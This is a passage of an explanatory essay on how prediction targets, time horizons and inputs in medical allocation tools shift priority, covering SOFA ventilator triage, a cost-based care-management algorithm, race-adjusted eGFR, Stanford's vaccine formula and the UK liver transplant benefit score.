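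Riviello and colleagues studied 498 patients with complete records whom their Massachusetts hospitals had scored during the surge of April and May 2020, in case rationing became necessary. The score discriminated about equally well for Black patients (AUC 0.76) and White patients (0.78), and the researchers detected no miscalibration in either group. But 15.2 per cent of Black patients fell into the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1 per cent of all other patients. Black patients were much more likely to have COVID-19, and the researchers found no racial difference in priority among patients with COVID-19 or among those without it.

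Only 12 of 79 Black patients were in the lowest group, and two or three fewer would have made the difference statistically insignificant. A sample this small could also hide real miscalibration. *Performance of crisis standards of care guidelines* reports that a score combining SOFA with other illnesses was modestly worse at predicting 28-day deaths for Black patients than for White patients. The Massachusetts result is therefore a plausible but not yet firm example of disadvantage without miscalibration.

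It also gives limited evidence of the April revisions' effect. Advocates had objected that counting existing illnesses would penalize minorities and disabled people, so on 20 April Massachusetts told hospitals to use a doctor's estimate of life expectancy instead. Patients expected to die within a year got 4 points, and those expected to die within five years got 2. Under the old method, 19 of 230 patients received the maximum of 4 points, and under the new one, 43 of 268 did. Among Black patients, the count went from 3 of 35 to 9 of 44. These were different patients in different weeks, so the revision may not have caused the rise, but the figures show no sign that it gave the protection its supporters wanted.

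The two problems need different remedies. Miscalibration requires a better score, for instance one that handles creatinine differently. If a calibrated score still puts one group last, the state has to decide whether to change the rule. It could set up a reserve, or it could raise the priority of patients from deprived areas, as Tolchin and colleagues suggest. It could also decide that saving the most lives matters more and accept the result. Recalibrating the score would not settle that decision, and a state that added a reserve without fixing a miscalibrated score would still misjudge the patients in the reserve.

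### The revised score

SOFA changed in October 2025 for the first time in about 30 years. In *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025) used data from 3.34 million patients' stays at 1,319 intensive care units in nine countries. They kept the six organ systems and the scale of 0 to 4 for each, added modern drugs and devices, and changed many of the thresholds. The AUC for predicting death in intensive care rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. Like the original, SOFA-2 is meant to describe organ failure, and it still excludes age.

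Some of the changes would matter a good deal in triage. *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress* reports that explicit rules now cover situations that used to depend on local judgement, including a fixed kidney grade for people on long-term dialysis. Staff may still assume a normal result when the coma scale is missing, so an untested patient can look healthier than they are. Patients receiving dialysis get the maximum kidney grade, but *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* points out that the decision to start dialysis may vary between hospitals. Two equally ill patients could therefore end up in different priority bands. The dialysis rule could also affect racial groups unequally. In Tolchin and colleagues' data, 16.2 per cent of Black patients had advanced kidney disease, compared with 7.5 per cent of White patients.

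Switching to SOFA-2 can change which patients meet the cut-offs in existing protocols. SOFA-2 gives a higher total than the old score for 11 per cent of patients and a lower one for others, according to *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension*. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* reports that changes in individual patients' classification between the two scores are poorly understood. Many hospitals calculate the score automatically from the electronic record. If a supplier switches that calculation to SOFA-2 while the state's protocol still gives first priority to "SOFA below 6", some patients' priority will change without any committee having decided that it should.

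## What a model is asked to predict

Ventilator protocols are meant to rank patients by their chance of survival, and SOFA measures something fairly close to that. Other tools rank people by an outcome that is not in the adopted rule. The developers of a statistical model must pick one recorded outcome for it to predict, called the prediction target. Records rarely contain need or benefit directly, so developers choose a stand-in, and the tool then ranks patients by it.

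### An algorithm that predicted spending

American health systems run care-management programmes that give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. These are expensive, so there are fewer places than people who could use them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited a widely used commercial algorithm for choosing who gets a place. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers were then applying tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year.

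This team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and prediction target, as well as data on what later happened to the patients, whereas outside researchers rarely see more of a commercial algorithm than its output. The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims (diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs, but not race) to calculate a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and the system prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

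The researchers asked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill. In symbols, a fair score on this test satisfies

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

where R is the risk score, H is the number of active chronic conditions in the year the score covers, and E means the average. The score failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings told the same story. Black patients had worse hypertension, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

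The gap almost disappeared when the researchers compared patients' spending instead of their illness. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. The algorithm was built to predict total medical spending in the coming year, and it did so about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending necessarily understated how ill Black patients were. They had less inpatient surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors, but could not determine how much each contributes.

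The algorithm's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted next year's bills, so this was value drift from the start. Even a perfect forecast of those bills would have ranked undertreated patients too low. The audit did not test the health systems' further assumption that the neediest patients would benefit most.

### Two equally sick patients

A made-up case shows the mechanism without reference to race. Three patients want two places in a programme. A full year of treatment costs $3,000 for each chronic condition. Patients E and G get full treatment. Patient F, who works shifts a long way from the clinic, gets 60 per cent of it. Nothing changes from one year to the next, and the model forecasts spending perfectly.

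| Patient | Chronic conditions | Treatment received | Predicted spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 4 | 100% | $12,000 |
| F | 4 | 60% | $7,200 |
| G | 3 | 100% | $9,000 |

The places go to E and G. F is just as ill as E and more ill than G, but does not get a place because F has had less care. If the target were the number of conditions, the places would go to E and F.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when spending is the only outcome on record, developers can do better by giving the model less information. Suppose half of all patients get full treatment and half get 60 per cent, and the model sees only how many conditions each person has. It predicts the average bill, which is $9,600 for anyone with four conditions and $7,200 for anyone with three. E and F now get the places, although the target is still cost.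 Last year's spending was the harmful input because differences in spending among equally ill patients reflect their access to care.

Their general result is that developers should leave out an input if, among patients who are alike in the other inputs, it rises with the stand-in but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. Under the same conditions, leaving out an input with no relation to the true outcome also helps. They tested this on synthetic records that the 2019 team had released. At every programme size, a model without past spending or demographic details found more high-need patients than a model with all the inputs, and it enrolled more Black patients. However, somebody has to judge how an input relates to true need, and the data can't confirm that judgement where need is unrecorded.

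### What changed when the target changed

The best-known figure from the 2019 audit, a rise in the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, came from a simulation. Government Technology, among others, presented it as what would happen if the algorithm were fixed. In the simulation, the researchers replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This procedure uses each patient's actual illness that year, which is not available when a forecast is made, and it only moves Black patients in and White patients out. The 46.5 per cent figure therefore describes the size of the disparity, and a hospital should not expect to reach it by buying a better model.

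The retraining experiment is a better guide. The researchers built three new models that differed only in their target, and none used race as an input. They trained each model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table shows which patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent, and those patients' share of the whole population's spending and illness.

| Prediction target | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
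|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Switching the prediction target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The other columns change much less, and all three models predict all three outcomes reasonably well. A hospital comparing products on accuracy would have had little reason to suspect that their rules were so different.

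Doctors did little to correct the ranking. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random enrolment within each band of risk score would have made that 18.3 per cent, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2 per cent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own set of 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The 2019 paper describes making such a change to the product as a goal.

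### The case for predicting cost

A defender of the algorithm can correctly reply that every target is a stand-in for something. A count of chronic conditions gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure, and it includes only conditions that someone has diagnosed. If one of F's four conditions is undiagnosed, F's record shows three, and F ties with G. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from diabetes. A model trained on blood tests predicts who has the disease, but if it is trained on whether a doctor has ever diagnosed diabetes, its predictions partly reflect who sees a doctor.

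Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable thing to predict, since the programmes exist partly to save money and patients with the largest future bills might benefit most. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. A health system that openly adopted "reduce our spending" as its rule would have much less reason to object to an algorithm that predicts cost.

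Even that health system should probably have picked another target. It wants to know how much the programme would reduce a patient's costs, and a patient can be very expensive without any of the expense being preventable. Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that care management works mainly by preventing emergencies, and that it raises spending on primary care. Avoidable cost is therefore a closer target than total cost, and in their experiment a model trained to predict it also selected 50% more Black patients than one trained on total cost.

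Cost is the natural target when the decision is about money. Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people, pays private health plans more for patients who are likely to cost more, so that plans do not lose money by covering them. Past undertreatment distorts these predictions too, because a formula fitted to old bills treats low spending as low need. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Medicare Study Shows Fair Payments for Diverse Populations Are Possible* (2025) describes research finding that changes to the formula could reduce racial disparities in payment without disrupting the system.

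No prediction target is perfect, but targets are not interchangeable. The 2019 audit could distinguish between them because it compared the algorithm's scores with laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which the algorithm had not been trained to predict.

### The race term in kidney-function equations

Adjusting a tool's inputs can change which patients get priority, even when its target is sensible. Doctors use creatinine levels in the blood to calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. A lower eGFR means worse kidney function. From 1999, widely used equations raised the eGFR of patients recorded as Black.

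In the United States, patients can start earning waiting time for a kidney once their eGFR falls to 20 or they begin dialysis, and waiting time is one of the main factors in who gets an organ. Suppose the race term raises a Black patient's estimate by 16 per cent, and the unadjusted estimate is falling by 3 points a year. Without the term, the patient would start earning time when the unadjusted estimate reached 20. The term delays the start until that estimate reaches 17.2, about eleven months later. Black patients therefore start earning time later, even though the written allocation rule is the same for everyone.

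(In SOFA, which uses creatinine without a race term, the error runs the other way and makes Black patients look sicker.)

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national allocation rules, banned race-based estimates from July 2022. Its policy for repairing past decisions, set out in *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, took effect on 5 January 2023 and gave every kidney programme a year to review its list. Hospitals had to backdate a Black candidate's waiting time if old records showed an eGFR that was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or less without it.

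A team led by Rohan Khazanchi published a study of the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Newsday reported in March 2026 that more than 21,000 Black candidates received credit, with a median gain of 1.7 years, in a system where the average wait is three to five years. By June 2025, 7,484 of them had a new kidney. Some would have received one without the credit, so the transplant rate among Black candidates is a better measure of the effect. That rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings immediately after the change and then levelled off, while the rate for other patients did not change significantly. This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else that happened in early 2023 could account for part of the rise.

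Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Some never qualified, but others may have missed out because they lacked paperwork. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* covers 274 Black patients whom one transplant centre considered eligible. The centre obtained credit for 109 but could not for 104 because the required laboratory records were missing. The others had died, left the list or already had a transplant. Khazanchi points out that some patients have no early results because doctors found their kidney disease only when their kidneys failed. Like a model that predicts spending, a remedy that depends on old blood tests does least for people who had little care.

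Coots and colleagues dispute the usual account of the race term. They say it was meant to make the estimates accurate on average for both groups, and that deleting it makes Black patients look sicker than they are, which risks unnecessary treatment. They favour newer equations that use a second blood marker, cystatin C, and are approximately accurate without race. They argue that policymakers who want Black patients to receive more kidneys should decide that openly rather than build it into a laboratory estimate.

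OPTN, by contrast, says that the term understated how sick some Black patients were. The two positions can be reconciled, because one multiplier for everyone recorded as Black can be right for the group's average and wrong for many people in it. With a cut-off at 20, those individual errors mean lost months of waiting time. But if Coots and colleagues are right about the averages, some of the backdated credit changes the rule in favour of people the system had served badly, rather than correcting a measurement. There are good arguments for that change, but they are separate from the argument that the equation was wrong.

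### Stanford's vaccine ranking

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine set aside seven of its first 5,000 staff doses of COVID-19 vaccine for residents, the doctors in training who were treating COVID-19 patients, according to ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020). It placed some senior doctors with far less exposure ahead of them.

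The algorithm that administrators blamed was a rules-based formula, written by hand without machine learning (STAT News, 2020). It gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48. Employees got points for being 25 or younger or 65 or older, and further points for how common COVID-19 was in their job and department. The formula also included the share of the hospital's COVID-19 tests that came from people in the same job. BigDATAwire (2020) questioned how well that share reflected anyone's actual risk.

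Residents rotate between units, so they had no assigned "location" and scored zero on that part of the formula, according to an email described by Palo Alto Online (2020). Most also fell between the two age bands. The formula counted a missing location as no exposure, just as SOFA counts a missing test as a healthy organ. This was close to the opposite of the truth for residents, who had no fixed unit because they worked in so many.

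Anyone could have found this formula's flaw before the list went out by working out one typical resident's score, whereas exposing the cost algorithm's flaw took an audit. Marketplace reported that no residents had helped design the formula and that staff had no way to give feedback once it was in use. Many other hospitals simply allocated doses by department. In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2020), residents said they understood that the error had been found on the Tuesday and that leaders had chosen not to revise the list before Friday's release. Stanford apologised after protests, dropped the formula and gave more doses to front-line trainees.

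### Audits since 2025

The evidence that researchers have better ways to detect bad prediction targets is stronger than the evidence that hospitals have stopped using those targets. Coots and colleagues wrote in 2025 that predicting expenses was still "a common strategy" for selecting patients for care-management programmes, but they cite the 2019 audit for this. Much of the newer work also uses the synthetic records released with that audit.

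Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used those records to show how an average can hide the problem. They converted the cost-based score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and grouped patients with similar medical histories. Overall, the score looked very accurate, predicting an average of 1.35 conditions per patient when the actual average was 1.36. But it predicted 0.78 too few for the sickest group, which made up a third of the data, and too many for the four healthier groups. For the 3 per cent with kidney disease and the most previous illness, it predicted an average of 4.3 conditions, when they had 7.7.

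The method also separates two sources of the racial gap. Black patients were more often in the sickest group (49 per cent against 33 per cent of White patients), where the score was too low for everybody. Within that group, the score was too low by a further 0.61 conditions for Black patients. A model trained on health showed no detectable error in any group, and only a small racial gap overall. A model trained on cost also overstated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 conditions, which an audit of race alone would have missed. These results confirm the 2019 diagnosis in more detail, but the study used synthetic data based on old records, so it can't show what hospitals use now.

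Other recent work proposes checking a tool's target before the tool goes into use. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method for comparing cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as targets with a sample of only 1,024 patients. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that a model can pass the standard tests of fairness between groups and still predict the wrong quantity. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before deployment, sets a minimum rank correlation of 0.70 between a model's scores and a measure of clinical need that is independent of the training target and that a clinician can defend. This check would probably have caught the cost algorithm. However, the framework treats the result as diagnostic and doesn't count it toward the overall pass mark, because it depends heavily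 on which measure of need the evaluator picks, so a tool with a bad target could still pass.

The evidence of change is firmer for race terms. Transplant programmes are no longer allowed to use them, and the American Heart Association's newer equations for cardiovascular risk leave race out. Those equations also predict a broader outcome than the older ones because they include heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. But an undated brief from CHCF, a Californian health foundation, describes a "long tail" of race-based tools that remain in the state's medical records software and laboratory ranges, with no inventory of them.

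Coots and colleagues discuss a heart-failure score that helps hospitals decide whom to admit to intensive and specialist care. The score gives Black patients a lower predicted risk of death because they died at a lower rate in the data used to build it. They suggest that the Black patients in those data may have had unusually good access to cardiologists. In a hospital that mainly serves poor and uninsured people, the score could underestimate Black patients' risk and direct scarce beds away from them.

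## How far ahead benefit is counted

A developer who chooses survival as the prediction target must also decide how many years of it to count. This cut-off, called the time horizon, can change which patients come first, even though it can look like a detail of data handling. It has changed who comes first for donor livers in the United Kingdom.

### The National Liver Offering Scheme

Until 20 March 2018, British donor livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates organs, then replaced this system with the National Liver Offering Scheme, under which it offers most livers from brain-dead donors to a named patient anywhere in the country.

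A working group had been comparing possible rules for allocating livers since November 2013. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group was to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* notes that the UK judges its schemes on outcomes from registration rather than from the operation, so deaths on the waiting list count against a scheme.

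*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compares three rules for offering livers. Need puts the patient with the shortest expected survival without a transplant first, utility puts the patient with the longest expected survival after one first, and benefit ranks patients by the difference between the two. The team fitted one model to survival on the waiting list and another to survival after transplant. Benefit did best when they simulated who would have received each liver under each rule, using past registrations that neither model had been fitted to, and counted deaths and years lived.

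The resulting transplant benefit score ranks only some patients. Patients with sudden liver failure and a few other urgent groups come first. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to the local centre, where doctors pick the recipient. When a liver from a brain-dead donor reaches the ordinary adult list, a random draw gives it a 10 per cent chance of going to patients with less common reasons for needing a transplant, ranked by waiting time. Otherwise it goes to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, ranked by benefit score.

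### The area between two curves

A survival curve plots a patient's chance of being alive against time. Write *S*₁(*t*) for the chance of being alive *t* days from now with the liver on offer, and *S*₀(*t*) for the chance without a transplant. The score is

TBS = ∫₀^1826 [*S*₁(*t*) − *S*₀(*t*)] d*t*

The area under one curve up to day 1,826 is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the next five years. The score is the area between the two curves, so it is measured in days and cannot exceed 1,826. The current version uses 16 facts about the patient, including age and blood results, and 6 about the donor.

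The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains the score more simply as a comparison of a patient's chances of being alive in five years with and without a transplant. That comparison would treat a patient who will die next month without a transplant the same as one who will die in four years, because neither would be alive at five years. The actual score uses the area between the two survival curves over the whole period, which is much larger for the first patient.

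The policy defines benefit as a difference in expected survival, with no time limit. The algorithm's five-year limit came from the records available to its developers. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) quotes the developers' explanation that five-year data "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not.

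A hypothetical case shows the effect the limit can have. A 30-year-old and a 65-year-old need the same liver. The younger patient would live 3 years without it and 40 years with it. The older patient would live 6 months without it and 15 years with it. Suppose these figures are certain, so that each survival curve is a rectangle.

| Counting stops after | Gain for the 30-year-old | Gain for the 65-year-old | First in line |
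|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 0.5 years | 65-year-old |
| 5 years | 2 years | 4.5 years | 65-year-old |
| 10 years | 7 years | 9.5 years | 65-year-old |
| 17.5 years | 14.5 years | 14.5 years | Tie |
| No limit | 37 years | 14.5 years | 30-year-old |

At any horizon up to 15 years, both patients would still be alive with the transplant when the counting stops. Their years after transplant therefore cancel out, and the liver goes to whoever would die sooner without it. Changing only the upper limit of the integral has turned a rule that maximizes life-years into one that prioritizes the sickest patient. Doubling the horizon to ten years would not help the younger patient. Real survival is uncertain and some people die soon after surgery, so the years never cancel out completely, but in the British scheme they come close.

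### Older and younger patients with equally bad livers

In 2024 a team led by Antony Attia measured how age affects the score's survival predictions. They used the records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough to join the waiting list. The researchers combined the records with representative synthetic data and calculated the score's predictions for people aged 25 to 49 and people aged 60 or over. They compared how ill the two groups were using UKELD, a blood-test score that British doctors use to decide who is ill enough for a transplant, and two foreign equivalents. The groups were equally ill by all three measures.

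| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older group's score is nearly double. Subtracting the medians suggests that about 600 days of the lead come from the prediction of survival without a transplant, and only 26 from the prediction of survival with one. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the second figure is so small because about 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant. Almost everyone's expected survival within that window is therefore around four and a half years, so this prediction hardly affects the ranking. They find this ironic, since modelling survival after transplant was supposed to be the main reason for adopting the score.

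Some older patients in the study with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, could score high enough to expect an offer. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease, to score that high. The American and Eurotransplant scores the team used for comparison favoured neither age group.

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. Younger patients did receive livers in the scheme's first year, however. Of 1,194 patients registered in 2018–19, 51 per cent of those aged 17 to 29 received one of the 559 livers studied, compared with 38 per cent of those aged 30 to 49 and 55 per cent of those in their sixties. Hospitals can decline an offer, so the recipient is not always the top scorer. But TechInformed's *Calls to tweak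 NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* reports that people aged 26 to 39 used to wait about 40 days longer than people over 60, and that by 2023 the difference had passed 200 days.

The five-year limit means that a young patient's later decades count for nothing, but it doesn't explain why the model predicts that an older patient with equally bad blood results will survive less than a third as long without a transplant. The prediction may be correct, in which case older patients need livers more urgently than UKELD shows. Attia's team suspected that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data had distorted the predictions. If so, the scheme also has a prediction error that extending the limit would not fix.

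### Patients with liver cancer

The predictions were plainly implausible for patients who had both chronic liver disease and cancer. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, added cancer to the details of simulated patients with chronic liver disease. The model then predicted that they would survive longer without a transplant, so their chance of an offer fell. A small tumour roughly doubled predicted survival. In the scheme's first three years, people with cancer rarely received livers through the score, and they were 1.58 times as likely as people with liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated.

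The scheme used separate models for patients with and without cancer, fitted to different groups of people, so their predictions did not have to agree. Its five-year time horizon made matters worse because it was too short to capture what a young patient gains from a liver and too long for the data on people still waiting for one. *National Liver Offering Scheme – Updating the Estimates*, a November 2021 paper from NHS Blood and Transplant, found that the registry held few deaths beyond two years on the list, since by then most patients had received a transplant, died or been taken off.

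Raj and other specialists defended the original ranking in a reply in *The Lancet*. They argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. A reader's comment beneath the essay by Narayanan and colleagues cites the reply.

For the update, the statisticians replaced the recorded waiting-list curves with curves built from published death rates, and tested 14 versions of the score on the 1,194 patients. People with cancer made up 21 per cent of this group but had received 12 per cent of the transplants. The working group rejected versions that put cancer patients first for fewer than 10 per cent of livers or for more than their share of the list. The version it recommended put them first for 15 per cent.

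| Simulated version | Deaths and removals | Livers with a cancer patient first | Expected patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme as it stood | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
| Recommended update | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

By the agency's own estimate, the update would save one more patient but lose 200 patient-years, about 5 per cent of the total. The group had in effect given cancer patients' share of livers some weight against total survival. There is a good case for doing so, and Allen and colleagues list equity of access among the scheme's aims. But this decision about who should get livers appears in a paper about updating estimates.

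The new estimates took effect on 4 October 2022. Simulations had suggested that the change would send more livers to older people, mainly because cancer patients are older. In the simulation of the recommended version, 63 per cent of patients in their sixties received one of the livers, compared with 55 per cent in reality, while the share among those aged 17 to 29 fell from 51 to 39 per cent. In May 2023 the agency also set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero, although it had been statistically significant in the models. In April 2025, seven patient organisations were still asking whether the cancer correction had worked.

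### The scheme's record

Allen and colleagues found that in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients lived longer after registering, and survival after transplant did not worsen. The last result matters because favouring the sickest patients might be expected to increase deaths after surgery.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) follows adult patients for longer. The first row below combines the years before the scheme.

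| Registered (years run from 20 March) | Died or removed as too ill within one year | Transplanted within one year | Still on the list at one year | Died or removed as too ill within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–17 | 11% | 67% | 17% | 13% (2014–16) |
| 2018/19 | 6% | 74% | 16% | 9% |
| 2019/20 | 8% | 70% | 19% | 9% |
| 2020/21 | 12% | 61% | 20% | 14% |
| 2021/22 | 9% | 59% | 27% | 11% |
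| 2022/23 | 9% | 60% | 25% | 12% |
| 2023/24 | 8% | 61% | 26% | 13% (first six months) |

Results were very good for the first two years, and then the pandemic disrupted transplants. Deaths and removals within a year have since stayed below their old level, even though a smaller share of patients now gets a liver in that time. This is arguably an achievement, but most of the improvement disappears when deaths and removals are counted over two years. About a quarter of patients are still waiting after one year, compared with a sixth before. Survival one year after transplant has not changed significantly.

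It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the score. The agency introduced it at the same time as national sharing, which by itself lets a very sick patient in one region receive a liver from another. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing and a better measure of need produced most of the improvement. Ranking by benefit did better than ranking by need alone in Allen and colleagues' simulation, but the simulation used the same survival models that critics later questioned.

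### Equal death rates as an aim or a fault

After 2018, the allocation of livers shifted from younger to older patients, and death rates on the waiting list evened out across ages. Whether that is a success depends on which half of the adopted rule we judge it by. If the aim is the fewest deaths on the list, livers should go to people who would otherwise die soon. Where more of those people are old, giving them livers will narrow the difference in death rates. By that standard, the narrowing is a sign that the scheme is working, even if nobody aimed at equality.

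The other half of the rule is to achieve the longest survival from registration, and the agency's web page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, said the public could expect more life-years from transplanted livers. A death at 30 takes away far more years of life than a death at 65. Counting whole lifetimes would mean accepting a higher death rate among older patients to prevent some deaths among younger ones, so equal rates would suggest that the scheme was not achieving the longest survival.

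The five-year limit settles this conflict in favour of preventing deaths soon. Measured against the promise of life-years, it is value drift from the start. Narayanan and colleagues quote a patient group that warned officials in 2015 that the limit would understate what younger adults gain, because it counted five years instead of a lifetime. The agency could have answered that it preferred to prevent near-term deaths at any age, and made that the stated rule. A lack of longer follow-up data is a practical reason for the limit, but it doesn't justify the ranking that results.

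Counting benefit over whole lifetimes also has serious drawbacks. It would credit young adults with decades more predicted benefit than older patients, so more older people would probably die waiting. Nobody could check those forecasts for a generation, and the British Liver Trust warns that doctors already find survival after transplant hard to predict.

Both versions also leave out how people live while they wait. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from the seven patient organisations, accepts that fewer people now die on the list and that the scheme never set out to equalize waiting times. It asks the agency to count quality of life as well. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after more than three years, was too ill to work by the second year and spent the days napping on a sofa, yet someone who survives a wait like that counts as a success in the death figures.

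### From benefit back to need

Narayanan and colleagues suggest three repairs: gather better data, constrain the score so that the ages of recipients match what society considers fair, or drop age as an input. They like the last option least, though they think it is the easiest to defend in public. Dropping age could also lead to more deaths, as it could in a ventilator score.

A 2025 review of the whole scheme went further. Its draft recommendations, described in PSC Support's *NLOS: Our Response to the Review* (29 September 2025), would rank patients by need, using quality of life and other clinical factors alongside UKELD, and would stop using age as an unadjusted variable. Patients with certain diagnoses would get standard extra points. The scheme would also gain a public score calculator and an appeals process, which it now lacks.

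PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors typically diagnose in patients in their twenties or thirties. The group welcomed most of this but asked the agency to let local centres keep allocating livers from donors whose hearts have stopped until the new system has proved fair. Doctors have been using those livers, which aren't allocated by the national score, to help younger patients whom the score ranks low.

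The policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still used the benefit score. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported that the review was complete and that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, one of the researchers who exposed the cancer problem, would lead its implementation. If the draft is adopted, Britain's explicit policy will be close to the need-first rule that its score has mostly produced in practice, but it will define need differently.

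### An AI selection committee with a one-year view

Before any score ranks patients, a committee of specialists has to decide who joins the transplant waiting list. *The AI Agent in the Room* (Hasjim, Azafar and Lee, 2024) describes an AI version of such a committee, built by researchers in Toronto. The paper was first posted in December 2024, and *The Lancet Digital Health* published it in April 2026. Several language-model agents each play one member of a transplant team, such as the surgeon, liver specialist, cardiologist or social worker, and together they accept or decline a candidate.

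*AI for Transplant Decision-Making*, from UHN, the Toronto hospital network where the team works, describes the test. The researchers used a database of about 8,400 liver candidates from 2004 to 2023. They analysed the outcomes of people who had received transplants and added simulated patients, including some with conditions that rule out a transplant. The system correctly identified 98 per cent of those who should not get one. It predicted a survival benefit with 92 per cent accuracy at six months and 95 per cent at one year.

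The last two figures are less impressive than they look. If 85 per cent of British recipients are alive after five years, a tool that approved all of them would be right about one-year survival at least 85 per cent of the time. The mistakes were mostly in cases involving cancer or a complicated medical history, where a human committee would most want help.

According to UHN, the committee asks whether a transplant is likely to improve survival at six months or one year. If the committee applied that rule literally, it would decline the 30-year-old in the invented case, who would be alive in a year with or without a transplant. In practice, the researchers counted an acceptance as wrong if the patient died within six months or a year of the operation, which measures survival after surgery but not how much the transplant improved it.

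This implies a rule of accepting the people most likely to survive the first year after a transplant. Survival beyond that year doesn't count, so a candidate who would live 14 months and one who would live 40 years pass equally easily. The rule also works against the sickest candidates if they have a high risk of dying during or soon after the operation, even when they have the most to gain. British doctors, by contrast, list only people they expect to live at least five years after a transplant. A patient whose cancer would probably kill them in the third year could pass the Toronto test and fail the British one.

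UHN presents the system as a way to make decisions less subjective and more consistent between hospitals, and the team is now evaluating it at centres in several countries. It may well improve consistency, but every hospital using it would apply the same one-year horizon. Candidates it declined would never reach the waiting list, so the horizon used in the allocation score would not affect them.

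## How competing criteria are weighted

The British liver score reduces all its criteria to one quantity, days of life gained. The American lung score adds up criteria with no common unit, such as urgency, fairness to children and the distance an organ has to travel, so somebody must decide how many points each is worth. OPTN, the US transplant network, made that decision openly and tested it in simulations, but a group the new score was meant to help received fewer lungs after the score took effect.

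### The composite allocation score

Until March 2023, OPTN sorted lung candidates into classes and offered each donor lung to one class at a time. Firm geographic boundaries could put a nearby patient ahead of a sicker one farther away. On 9 March 2023 it replaced the classes with a composite allocation score, which it calculates afresh for every candidate each time a lung becomes available:

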